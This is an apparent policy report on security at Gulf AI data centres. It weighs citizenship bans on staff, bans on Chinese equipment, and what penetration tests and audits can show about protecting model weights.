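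Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems in July 2025, and the Pentagon later banned the practice for all its technology vendors. ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used digital escorts to oversee foreign engineers on a cloud service for other parts of the government, including the Justice Department's antitrust division. Microsoft is one of the two main operators in the UAE, though these cases don't show that it uses such engineers there. A promise to keep out Chinese personnel has to specify whether it covers remote support, and someone has to check the login records.

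Before the ban, the Pentagon allowed some foreign engineers to work under escort if they could only view a system and not change it. View-only access is safer than other escorted work because it doesn't depend on the escort spotting a bad command in time, but the engineer can still read whatever is on the screen.

### Who steals technology

Nobody has published figures on insiders at Gulf data centres, so the evidence has to come from American court cases. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examines 276 people charged under the main US law against trade-secret theft between 1996 and 2020. Prosecutors accused 46 percent (about 127 people) of stealing for someone in China and 42 percent of stealing for an American person or company.

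Kim used names as a rough guide to ancestry and counted 104 defendants of Chinese descent. Court papers or press releases identified 44 percent of them, about 46 people, as Chinese nationals. Even if all 46 were stealing for China, they made up little more than a third of those accused of doing so, and a citizenship ban would have let in the rest. The real share of Chinese nationals may be higher, because Kim counted defendants as US citizens unless the documents gave another nationality.

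*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) examines the birthplaces of 1,485 identified spies who were active in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Its wide definition of a spy includes illegal arms exporters and some people still awaiting trial. Of those who spied for China, 62 percent were born there, 24 percent in the United States and 7 percent in Taiwan. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but people who were born in China and later became citizens elsewhere, like the Canadian in the table, probably account for part of the gap between a third and 62 percent.

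Spies' motives also vary. Among Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, money accounted for 28 percent of the motives Herbig recorded, and divided loyalties accounted for 22 percent. Wanting to please someone, resentment at work and a wish for recognition made up most of the rest. Two-thirds of these spies were born in the United States. Her study covers only US citizens, so it can't show how often foreigners spy, but many of the motives she recorded could lead someone with no Chinese background to help China.

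None of the three rules would have excluded Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who liked gambling and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman from Taiwan who had become a US citizen, paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered him a future partnership. Bergersen gave Kuo secret information about arms sales to Taiwan, believing it would go to Taiwan, but Kuo sent it to China. Kuo's other source was a retired American air force officer. The first defendant in the Super Micro case, a prosecution over smuggled AI servers, is also a US citizen.

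### How much risk a ban removes

A simple formula helps to show what these facts mean for a workforce. Let *s* be the excluded group's share of the staff before the ban, and *r* the risk that one of its members will leak something, relative to the risk from anyone else. If an ordinary employee's risk is 1, the average across the workforce is (1 − *s*) + *sr*, which equals 1 + *s*(*r* − 1). If the operator then replaces everyone in the excluded group with ordinary employees, the average falls to 1. The ban has removed this share of the insider risk:

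*s*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

Suppose the excluded group makes up 5 percent of the staff and its members are 10 times as risky as others. The ban then removes 0.45/1.45, or 31 percent, of the risk. If they are twice as risky, it removes only about 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the group's share of staff or its relative risk for a data centre in the UAE.

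The American data suggest only a very uncertain value for *r*. Nowrasteh found that people born in China were 16 times as common among identified spies as in the population. That makes *r* about 18 when they are compared with everyone else, and a ban on 5 percent of staff would then remove 46 percent of the risk. But his sample includes spying for any country, and the UAE bans are mainly about China. Counting only spying for China raises *r* to about 200, and the ban would then remove 91 percent of the risk.

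Such a high *r* is misleading for a workplace because Nowrasteh's comparison group is the whole US population, including children and millions of people with no secrets to steal. The right comparison is between colleagues with the same access. People born in China were about 0.8 percent of that population, but their share of American engineers with valuable secrets is surely larger. If it were 8 percent, *r* for spying for China would fall from about 200 to about 19.

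Investigators may also find more Chinese spies because they look for them, as Nowrasteh warns. In Kim's sample, 25 percent of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of anything more serious than lying to investigators or a similar offence, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a Stanford summary of research on cases up to 2021, also reports that courts more often acquitted defendants with Chinese names or dismissed their cases. If all the defendants in Kim's sample without a more serious conviction were innocent of the more serious charges, figures based on charges would overstate the relative risk by nearly a fifth, which is a modest error. Thefts that nobody investigated because the thief didn't fit the profile could distort the figures much more, but court records don't show how many there were.

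The formula also assumes that recruiters don't turn to the people who remain. A foreign intelligence service that can't place a Chinese citizen in the building could look for someone like Bergersen. But many spies aren't recruited. Of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, 59 percent volunteered, according to Herbig. If the same share of spies in the excluded group would have volunteered, and recruiters replaced all the others with remaining staff, the ban in the 5 percent example would still remove about 18 percent of the insider risk, instead of 31 percent.

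The 31 percent reduction applies only to insider risk. If insiders accounted for a fifth of a site's total leakage risk, the bans would reduce that total by about 6 percent. They are cheap enough that they may still be worth having, but they can't provide much of a site's protection.

### Is citizenship the right test?

One objection is that citizenship bans discriminate. US law and the UAE's 2021 labour law both prohibit employers from discriminating by national origin. Citizenship is legally distinct from national origin, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that the main federal ban on national-origin discrimination does not generally cover citizenship, so G42's policy may be lawful. But managers may apply the policy loosely and turn away the Canadian as well, which would be discrimination by origin. American prosecutions give some grounds for this worry. About a third of the Asian American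 citizens in Kim's sample were never convicted of anything more serious than a false statement or similar offence.

A ban also excludes people with useful skills. Nowrasteh concludes that Chinese espionage does not justify a broad ban on travel and immigration from China, because the costs would exceed the benefits. His calculation covers a whole country, whereas a data centre with a few hundred posts can probably fill them with other people. But excluding people can also cause leakage. In a letter published with Kim's study, Gary Locke, a former US ambassador to China, recalls the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. American officials accused Qian of communist sympathies in the 1950s but never charged him. He went back to China in 1955 and became the father of its rocket programme.

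False assurance seems the more serious problem for a data centre. The Pentagon had a rule about citizenship and residence, and its officials thought the rule was working while engineers in China maintained its systems. ProPublica reports that officials did not notice this under three presidents. An operator that trusts its passport check may likewise pay less attention to an American with gambling debts.

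Defenders of citizenship rules reasonably argue that the Chinese state has power over its citizens that employers and other governments don't have. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and experts told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. Officials can also put pressure on relatives at home, so even a loyal employee might give in. US export law also relies on citizenship. A company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee is generally treated as exporting it to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

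There is little evidence on coercion. In Herbig's study, coercion was a main motive for five of the 68 Americans who began spying before 1980, when communist governments could threaten relatives in Eastern Europe, and for none who began later. But the study did not include Chinese citizens, whom this argument is about.

Concern about state pressure applies most strongly to the engineer in Shanghai, whom the police can visit the same day, and next to anyone with close family in China. That includes the Canadian but may not include the man who has spent 20 years in Abu Dhabi. Citizenship is a rough proxy for location and family ties, but a guard can check a passport in a minute, while investigating someone's family, debts and past employers takes weeks and has to be repeated. An operator can spend those weeks when only a few hundred people have access to equipment worth billions of dollars.

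## What does a ban on Chinese equipment protect against?

An operator that has vetted all its staff still depends on the companies that made its equipment, because a manufacturer may be able to access its products long after selling them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company, had supplied G42 with servers and other data centre hardware, according to *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023). In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would phase out its purchases from Huawei.

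### What G42 has reportedly done

Semafor reported in September 2024 that G42 had built its new data centres entirely from Western hardware and had removed every part with ties to China from its older ones, including unplugged parts. G42 had also physically separated its computing equipment from all other systems, including security cameras and cooling.

No named source supports these claims. Semafor attributed the claim about Western hardware to "people familiar with the matter" and gave no source for the stripping or the separation. G42 declined to comment. A year later, a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company's security was built to "meet and exceed license conditions", a general assurance that doesn't confirm the specific claims. G42 lists "segregation mechanisms" in its description of its Regulated Technology Environment, but doesn't explain what they separate or where the equipment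 comes from. Peng did speak on the record, but a company can stop buying from Huawei and still have Huawei parts in its racks. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42 began dismantling its Chinese hardware in 2024.

In the claim about Western hardware, "Western" more likely refers to the brand than to where the hardware was made. The claim can't be literally true, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's advanced chips. It is also doubtful for smaller parts such as optical transceivers, which are plug-in components that turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between servers over glass fibre. A large AI cluster needs huge numbers of them. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reports, citing the research firm Counterpoint, that Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2025.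 The parts distributor Fusion Worldwide puts two Chinese makers' share of Nvidia's 800-gigabit transceivers at roughly 60 percent. G42 may have ordered alternatives, but nobody has reported that it did.

G42 had received only a first batch of the chips that Washington approved in November 2025 before the UAE rule of July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 will therefore probably buy most of its campus's network equipment while no published American rule restricts the equipment's origin.

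### What paragraph 3 of the guidelines would exclude

BIS was more exact in paragraph 3 of the 2025 security guidelines. As CustomsMobile reproduces the text, a VEU must show that it has "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on certain products from companies headquartered in a Group D:5 country or Macau, namely advanced AI chips, machines containing them, and advanced networking equipment. BIS defines the networking equipment by export classification codes, which cover products including very fast links between computers, telecoms systems and products that encrypt data. The rule applies according to where the maker has its headquarters, so an American company's switch is acceptable even if a factory in China assembled it.

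A VEU must also stop depending on anything on the Covered List, which is maintained by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC can add a company only after Congress or a body with national security expertise decides that its equipment poses an unacceptable risk, as 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026) explains. The main effect of listing in the United States is that the FCC refuses to approve new models for sale. Listed companies could still sell older models there until the FCC moved to bar those imports in June 2026, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

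The list that the FCC (2026) published in July includes telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also includes cameras from two other Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, when the cameras are used to guard government buildings or critical infrastructure.

BIS did not tie paragraph 3 to a particular version of the list, so a VEU's obligations would presumably grow with it. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list has expanded from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign-made technology. In 2026 the FCC added routers and power inverters made in any foreign country, unless the government exempts them. The router entry covers devices for the home, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, so it hardly affects a data centre. The entry for inverters, which convert direct current from batteries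 or solar panels into alternating current, is more relevant. Under it, a German inverter in Abu Dhabi counts as foreign, just as a Chinese one does.

In August the FCC (2026) narrowed the inverter entry to devices that work alongside the public grid and can accept a remote connection. The Pentagon had advised that a failure in any other inverter would have only "local impacts". The narrower entry makes sense for protecting the American grid, but a local impact in a data centre could cut power to every server.

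| Item | Would paragraph 3 exclude it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server with Huawei's AI chips | Yes | Advanced chips from a company based in China |
| Huawei switch between servers | Yes | Networking equipment, and on the FCC's list |
| Hikvision camera at the entrance | Probably | Listed where it guards critical infrastructure |
| American company's switch, assembled in China | No | The maker is based in the United States |
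| Chinese transceiver plugged into that switch | Unclear | Depends on its classification code and on what a "dependency" is |
| German inverter that can feed the grid and has a remote connection | Apparently, since July 2026 | On the FCC's list unless exempted |
| Chinese backup power unit that serves only the building | Probably not | Outside the FCC's narrower definition |
| Chinese cooling system with remote controls | No | Neither BIS nor the FCC lists cooling equipment |

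BIS didn't define "dependencies". An unplugged switch in a storeroom isn't a dependency in the ordinary sense, so G42 reportedly went further than BIS would have required. But paragraph 3 mostly leaves out power supplies, cooling, building controls and small components. In July 2026 the FCC voted to bar US sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). However, Kwon reports that the FCC's final rules left out optical transceivers.

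BIS also required VEUs to follow the Commerce Department's restrictions on risky foreign technology in the United States. Such restrictions might eventually have closed some of these gaps. But the Trump administration has shelved planned curbs on sales of Chinese hardware for American data centres, according to a Reuters report summarised in Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). American officials have therefore asked more of Gulf data centres than they require of American ones.

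### How a supplier could do harm

A **back door** is a hidden way into a product, such as a secret password or a function that starts when a particular signal arrives. In a switch that connects AI servers, it could let an outsider copy passing data or reach other machines. Removing the switch is the only dependable defence. Separating networks doesn't help when the switch is already inside the protected network, and the switch may also hide its traffic from the people monitoring that network.

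Most of the protection against a compromised camera or cooling unit comes from keeping it on a separate network from the model weights. Someone who controls a camera can watch staff typing, but can't reach the weights if no link connects the two networks. In 2013 hackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the American retailer Target, where they eventually took about 40 million payment card numbers. Target's mistake was to leave a path from the contractor's account to its payment systems, and the origin of the equipment made no difference.

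Separating the networks doesn't ensure that the machines keep running, though. An attacker who shuts down the cooling can force the operator to switch off its chips without touching a server. Staff can also undo the separation by connecting a maintenance laptop to both networks, so someone has to keep checking that the networks are still separate.

Removing unplugged parts helps less, but it has some value. Technicians may put a spare back into service in an emergency, and an inspector can enforce a rule against all Chinese parts without working out which ones are in use.

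A **malicious update** can make a product dangerous after it has passed inspection. A ban stops updates from Chinese manufacturers, but hackers can also break into American manufacturers and tamper with their updates. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and that about 18,000 customers had received them. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation after its staff noticed an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account. The main safeguard is therefore monitoring, along with testing updates on isolated machines before installing them more widely, although known flaws remain unpatched during the tests.

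**Remote maintenance** gives a supplier's engineers a legitimate login. Removing Huawei's equipment ends the need for Huawei's logins, but the replacement supplier has its own support staff, who may be in China, as some of Microsoft's were. The operator has to control the connection by keeping it closed by default, opening it for one job at a time and recording what the engineer does. If the maintenance network has no route to the servers, a mistake on that network does less damage.

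A supplier also has **leverage** over its customers. It can withhold spare parts or, if it has a remote connection, switch products off. Reuters reported in 2025 that solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024. Cutting the connection prevents a remote shutdown. Separation and monitoring don't protect against withheld parts, but an operator can stockpile spares or change suppliers.

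Replacing Chinese suppliers gives another country leverage over the buyer. If G42 replaces Huawei with American companies, Washington gains the power to cut off G42's parts and updates, which seems to be part of the appeal for Washington. Lim (2024) reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's deal with G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. China would also keep some leverage. Fusion Worldwide cites an estimate that Western transceiver makers would need 12 to 24 months to replace the Chinese supply. They would still need indium, and China refines about 70 percent of it.

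### Has anyone found a Huawei back door?

American officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its equipment exposes customers to espionage. Lim notes that Huawei has long denied this. Nobody has published conclusive proof that Huawei deliberately built a back door for the Chinese state.

The closest cases rest largely on unnamed sources. In 2021 the news agency Bloomberg reported that a Huawei software update had carried spying code into an Australian phone network in 2012 and that the code had then deleted itself. Huawei denied it. The French newspaper Le Monde reported in 2018 that data from the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had built and equipped, had gone to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Staff had noticed that the network was busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the building was almost empty. China denied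 the report. If it is true, monitoring detected the transfers, but only after five years.

Britain probably made the most thorough public attempt to settle the question. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre where specialists examined its products under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software and could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The specialists had trouble confirming that the code they reviewed was the code running in British networks. Officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

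This supports the ban, because an accidental flaw is as useful to a spy as a deliberate one, and the manufacturer can honestly call it a mistake. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within two days, so the Chinese state may learn of a weakness before foreign customers have a fix. British specialists with years of special access couldn't vouch for Huawei's software, so a data centre operator is unlikely to do better by inspecting it.

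The lack of a proven back door is also only weak evidence that none exists. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 and used its products to read other governments' messages for decades. Journalists published the full story only in 2020. A government that controls a supplier can evidently keep such an operation secret for a long time.

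The best-documented Chinese intrusions, however, didn't require Chinese equipment. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, broke into AT&T, Verizon and other American phone companies and stole call records. In August 2025 American and allied agencies listed flaws that the group and related hackers had exploited in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The flaws were publicly known, one of them since 2018, and the agencies had not seen the hackers use any unknown ones. An operator could follow paragraph 3 and still be open to the same attack if it was slow to install updates.

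The largest American phone companies had little Huawei equipment in their networks, so the Salt Typhoon hackers attacked what was there. The case therefore doesn't show that Huawei equipment would have been safe, but it does show that a ban can't replace prompt updates and close monitoring. A ban is easiest to justify for switches and other equipment on the computing and management networks, where isolation can't contain a bad device. An operator probably gets more security for its money by isolating a cooling unit than by banning it.

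### What replacement costs

In March 2020, the United States passed a law creating a programme, often called "rip and replace", to pay small phone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress first provided about $1.9 billion, as 观察者网 notes. The companies' approved costs came to about $5 billion, so the FCC could cover only around 40 percent of each company's bill. Congress authorised the remaining $3 billion or so in December 2024. In the meantime, some companies kept running equipment that the government had declared an unacceptable risk.

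G42's task was easier than that of a rural phone company, which has little money and has to replace equipment on towers spread over a huge area without interrupting service. G42 is rich and had a limited number of buildings to clear. Semafor described the work as done only nine months after Peng announced the end of Huawei purchases, which is fast but believable. New sites have nothing to replace, so the only extra cost is the difference in price between Chinese and other equipment.

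The American programme also required companies to account for what they removed and how they disposed of it. G42 has not published a list of the Chinese parts it removed or independent confirmation that the work is complete.

### Humain's promise

Saudi Arabia's Humain has made a narrower promise, but it did so publicly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told an interviewer that Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

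Amin's statement covers only purchases from Huawei. It leaves open whether Humain may buy from ZTE or Hikvision, rent space in a building that already contains Huawei equipment, or use a contractor that brings its own Huawei equipment. The other guarantees may cover these cases, but Humain hasn't published them.

When the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips three weeks later, BIS was still "engaging" with Humain and G42 about the security requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). If BIS wrote the Huawei pledge into Humain's licence, the pledge is still binding. Otherwise, it is only a statement made in an interview, and breaking it would embarrass Humain but not violate the licence.

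### Does a clean building matter on a Huawei network?

The UAE's two main phone companies, e& and du, have both used Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, as have Saudi carriers. Data travelling to or from a data centre may therefore pass through Huawei equipment a few kilometres away.

Banning Chinese equipment inside a data centre helps even if the network outside still uses it. If the operator encrypts the data before it leaves the building and keeps the keys inside, a Huawei router along the route can't read it. Semafor reports that G42's computing systems use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. A switch inside the building is more dangerous because it may handle data before encryption and can be used to attack the servers directly.

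Even if the data is encrypted, whoever controls the outside router can see how much of it moves, when, and between which addresses, which might reveal that a developer is transferring a new model. They can also store the data in the hope of decrypting it later, and can slow or cut the connection. If employees log in with codes sent by text message, someone inside the phone network could intercept the codes, so the operator should use physical security keys instead.

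An operator can reduce these risks by leasing separate fibre lines from more than one carrier. BIS may have meant to require something stricter. The FCC's entry for Huawei covers both its equipment and telecoms services "using such equipment", and paragraph 3 applies to listed services too. Read literally, paragraph 3 would have forbidden a VEU in Abu Dhabi to depend on any carrier that sends its data through a Huawei router.

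## How is access tested, and what do repeated tests show?

Bans on people and equipment protect a data centre only if its doors, guards and procedures keep unauthorised people out. G42 told Semafor in 2025 that its security provides "verifiable assurance" against diversion and misuse. How much an outsider can verify depends on the kind of check, and people use "audit" to mean at least four kinds, which produce very different evidence.

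### Reading, touring, attacking and watching

A document review covers the operator's policies, guard rotas, visitor logs and staff files. Stefani (2000), reporting in *Aviation Security* for the US Transportation Department's inspector general, found that 35 percent of the staff files examined at six American airports lacked evidence of a complete five-year background check. Nine percent of the active passes belonged to people who no longer needed them, including some who had lost their jobs. But a reviewer can't tell from a signed form alone whether it is true. One Florida firm pleaded guilty after certifying, at least 70 times, background checks that it had not done.

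A guided visit lets outsiders see the fences, locks and guards and question the staff. The host usually chooses the day, the route and the people who answer. Visitors can see that a door is locked during the day, but they can't tell whether someone posing as a contractor could talk his way through it at night. Microsoft officials told CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. If so, G42 removed some of it, but the visits can't show that none remains.

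In a penetration test, testers try to get in. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, describes them as imitating an adversary within limits of time, resources and skill, under rules that all parties agree on beforehand. Getting in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers could not get in by those methods at that time.

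Continuous monitoring relies on cameras, badge readers, door sensors and software logs. It covers the long stretches between visits and can catch a propped-open door or a login at an odd hour. It misses differences the sensors can't detect, so when an intruder follows an employee through a door, the log may show only one valid badge. NIST uses "continuous" for monitoring that happens often enough to support decisions about risk, so it need not be constant, and the organisation picks the frequency. Similar tools can track where chips are and what tenants run on them, though both tasks have their own difficulties.

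### What BIS required in paragraph 14

In paragraph 14 of its 2025 security guidelines, BIS drew on all of these except the tour. Paragraph 11 gave BIS's own officials the right to audit records and facilities. The guidelines have probably never bound an operator.

A VEU's data centres had to meet NIST's controls in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for approving cloud services. That level is meant for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. BIS also named nine controls separately, including round-the-clock guards at the entrances and test break-ins at the building.

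BIS's physical requirements allowed no windows in the server core. Outside, the operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system, with a response time of 15 minutes. That is fast enough only if the walls and locks delay an intruder for longer, because someone already beside a rack could plug in a small device and leave before anyone responded.

Every year an outside assessor had to attest that the site complied. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. The operator had to make the attestation available to BIS, but nobody had to publish it. Microsoft's digital escorts are a reason for caution, because Microsoft also had this kind of assessor.

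CA-8(3), facility penetration testing, is the control that deals most directly with break-ins. NIST requires an organisation to "employ a penetration testing process" that includes "attempts to bypass or circumvent controls associated with physical access points to the facility". These attempts take place at an "organization-defined frequency" and can be "announced" or "unannounced". The organisation here is the data centre operator, so the operator decides how often the testers come and whether its guards know about it. The wording alone would allow one announced attempt every five years.

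FedRAMP fills in many of NIST's blanks for the controls in its own baseline, and expects a penetration test of a cloud system at least once a year. BIS added CA-8(3), which isn't in that baseline, and left both of its blanks open, although officials could presumably have rejected an applicant who planned to test too rarely.

The previous edition of NIST's catalogue, which Cloudaware's *PE-3 (6) Facility Penetration Testing* reproduces, was stricter and required penetration attempts to be unannounced. Under the US military checklist in STIG Viewer's *Physical Penetration Testing* (2025), inspectors still look for periodic, unannounced attempts to get into key computing facilities, and the results should go to the site's commander.

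CA-8(3) also has no pass mark, so an operator complies by running the tests, even if the testers get in every time. An assessor could therefore truthfully attest that a site with useless locks complies with CA-8(3), though the assessor ought to object to the locks under other controls. NIST separately requires a written plan for fixing the weaknesses that assessments find, and a reader who wants to know whether a site is safe would do better to ask for that plan before the certificate.

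### G42's hired attackers

Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reported in September 2024 that G42 had hired US Defense Department contractors to "red team" its data centres, which means imitating a real adversary to find weaknesses in their defences. Such contractors are normally private firms that also work for the Pentagon, so their involvement doesn't mean that the Pentagon ran the tests or approved the results.

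Semafor didn't name the contractors or say how often they ran tests, what G42 allowed them to try, or whether they got in. A red team can send fake emails, telephone staff with invented stories and attack the network without visiting the site, so it isn't clear that G42 has tested physical entry.

Neither G42 nor any contractor appears to have published results since then. G42 later announced that it intended to build a new assurance framework that would give "continuous, verifiable visibility" into the location, control and use of its American chips. In 2026 the US State Department acknowledged G42's progress and linked the UAE's continued access to American chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which relays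 a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to outside compliance checks. The article doesn't report who does the checking or what they have found. American officials may well have seen unpublished test results, and these may be good, but outsiders can't tell.

### The CSIS visit

The CSIS paper gives the fullest public account by outsiders, from a visit to the UAE in October 2024. The visit included a tour of a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft, about a tenth the size of the first 200 megawatts at the new campus. The paper reports that the site's controls included more than 100 from NIST's catalogue and those required by the Commerce Department's export licence. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that the security matched ordinary commercial standards in the United States.

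The paper reports no evidence against this and calls it plausible, but its authors could not fully verify G42's claims about its wider controls. It describes a tour and conversations, but no attempt to bypass any safeguards. The UAE government paid for travel and accommodation for some of the delegation, though not for the participants from RAND, and had no say in the text. The paper is openly sceptical of the UAE in several places, so the paid travel doesn't seem to have biased it in the UAE's favour.

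Matching American commercial practice is a more modest achievement than the "gold standard" G42 calls its compliance framework. As CSIS points out, commercial security is mainly about privacy and ordinary cybercrime, which are different problems from a full attack by a state like China. Criminals want something they can sell and will usually move on to an easier target, while a state that wants the model weights in one particular building can spend years on it, pay an employee, get someone a job with the cleaning contractor or tamper with a delivery. Commercial testers rarely have permission to bribe a guard, so even a perfect score from them leaves those routes untested.

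CSIS has the same doubt about commercial data centres in the United States, so none of this makes G42's site worse than an American one. It cites a RAND analysis which concluded that neither AI companies nor cloud providers in either country have the security needed to protect model weights.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose G42 did publish its results, and every attempt to get in had failed. How reassuring would that be?

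Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that it is the same every time and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* tests all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a long clean record unlikely, so the record lets us rule out high values. By the usual convention, we rule out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper limit:

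*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, with no break-in | How long that takes with a test every three months | Upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 53 percent |
| 12 | 3 years | 22 percent |
| 60 | 15 years | 5 percent |

A clean record after a year of quarterly tests is still compatible with an intruder getting in about half the time. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 clean tests. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the true chance could be close to zero, but four tests are too few to show that.

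Even with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, an intruder who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Repeated attempts are a realistic worry for a network, where a hacker who fails can try something else the next day, but less so for a door, where a failed attempt may end in arrest.

If each attempt has probability *p* of success and *c* of capture, an intruder who keeps trying until he gets in or gets caught will succeed with probability *p*/(*p* + *c*). With *p* at 5 percent and *c* at 45 percent, he succeeds 10 percent of the time. If *c* is only 5 percent, he succeeds half the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to get him in. An operator that records only whether testers got in therefore loses important information about how often staff noticed and stopped them.

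An operator also has less reason to hide a failure than it might think, because one break-in in sixty tests is much better evidence of security than none in twelve. The sixty tests put an upper limit of about 8 percent on the break-in rate.

### Why real tests are weaker evidence

Tests are seldom a fair sample of what an intruder would try, although the formula assumes they are. In undercover tests at eight major American airports in 1998 and 1999, for example, investigators who followed employees through doors reached secure areas in 71 of 75 attempts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*. At vehicle gates they succeeded in only 7 of 43. A team that tested only the gates would have reported a 16 percent success rate, while a real intruder would have used the doors and got in 95 percent of the time. Repeating one method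 doesn't help much either, because twelve attempts on the same gate by the same team are closer to one test than to twelve.

Tests can also be unreliable when staff know they are being tested. Johnson (2019) told Congress in *Aviation Security* how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, tested its own staff. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said staff often recognised tests because officials used the same bag every time. When headquarters ran parallel tests to check the local ones, the local results fell short of TSA's own quality threshold. A separate TSA team kept its tests secret by testing several checkpoints at once and leaving the airport after the first round, before word could spread. A data centre has far fewer entrances and guards than an airport, so a test there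 would probably be even harder to keep secret.

The operator normally pays the testers too. It agrees the rules with them and can hire someone else next year. NIST describes an independent tester as having no actual or apparent conflict of interest, and a firm that hopes for another contract seems unlikely to meet that standard in full. Testers also have a reason to find problems, because a client has little reason to keep paying a firm that never finds any. But a firm can report every weakness privately and still let the client describe the result in public however it likes.

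Defences also change as guards leave, builders cut new entrances and contractors get master keys. Sixty monthly tests take five years, and by then many of the people the first testers met will have gone. At the UAE–US campus, most of the planned buildings don't exist yet, so old results would apply to only a small part of the site.

In some ways, tests are harsher than real intrusions. Under NIST's standard method, testers start with full knowledge of the system, which a real intruder would have to acquire, and testers who are caught can show a letter of authorization and avoid punishment. On the whole, though, the problems with testing probably make an operator's own record overstate its security.

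### What undercover testers found elsewhere

Government agencies have published far more test results than data centre operators have. For *Federal Protective Service* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent investigators into 14 federal buildings with bags that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. GAO also reviewed the results of the guard service's own undercover tests. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 medical facilities for veterans. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) adds that only two of the 30 had metal detectors, and that one was not in use and officers did nothing when the other went off.

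The figures for airport checkpoints are less reliable because the underlying reports are secret. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* relied on officials whom the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or its inspector general had briefed in 2015. For a later round of tests, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) relied on one source, who said that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark".

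| Testers and place | What they tried to do | How often they succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department, 8 airports, 1998–99 | Enter secure areas | 117 of 173 (68 percent) | Los Angeles Times |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 10 airports, December 1999–January 2000 | Enter secure areas unchallenged | 40 percent | Stefani |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 83 airports, February–March 2000 | Enter secure areas unchallenged | 31 percent | Stefani |
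| Federal guard service, reported in 2010 | Bring in prohibited items | 35 of 53 (66 percent) | GAO |
| DHS, airport checkpoints, reported in 2015 | Bring in mock weapons or explosives | 67 of 70 (96 percent) | ABC News |
| DHS, airport checkpoints, reported in 2017 | Get past screening | Roughly 80 percent | Kerley and Cook |
| Federal guard service, 2020–23 | Bring in prohibited items | About half of 488 | GAO |
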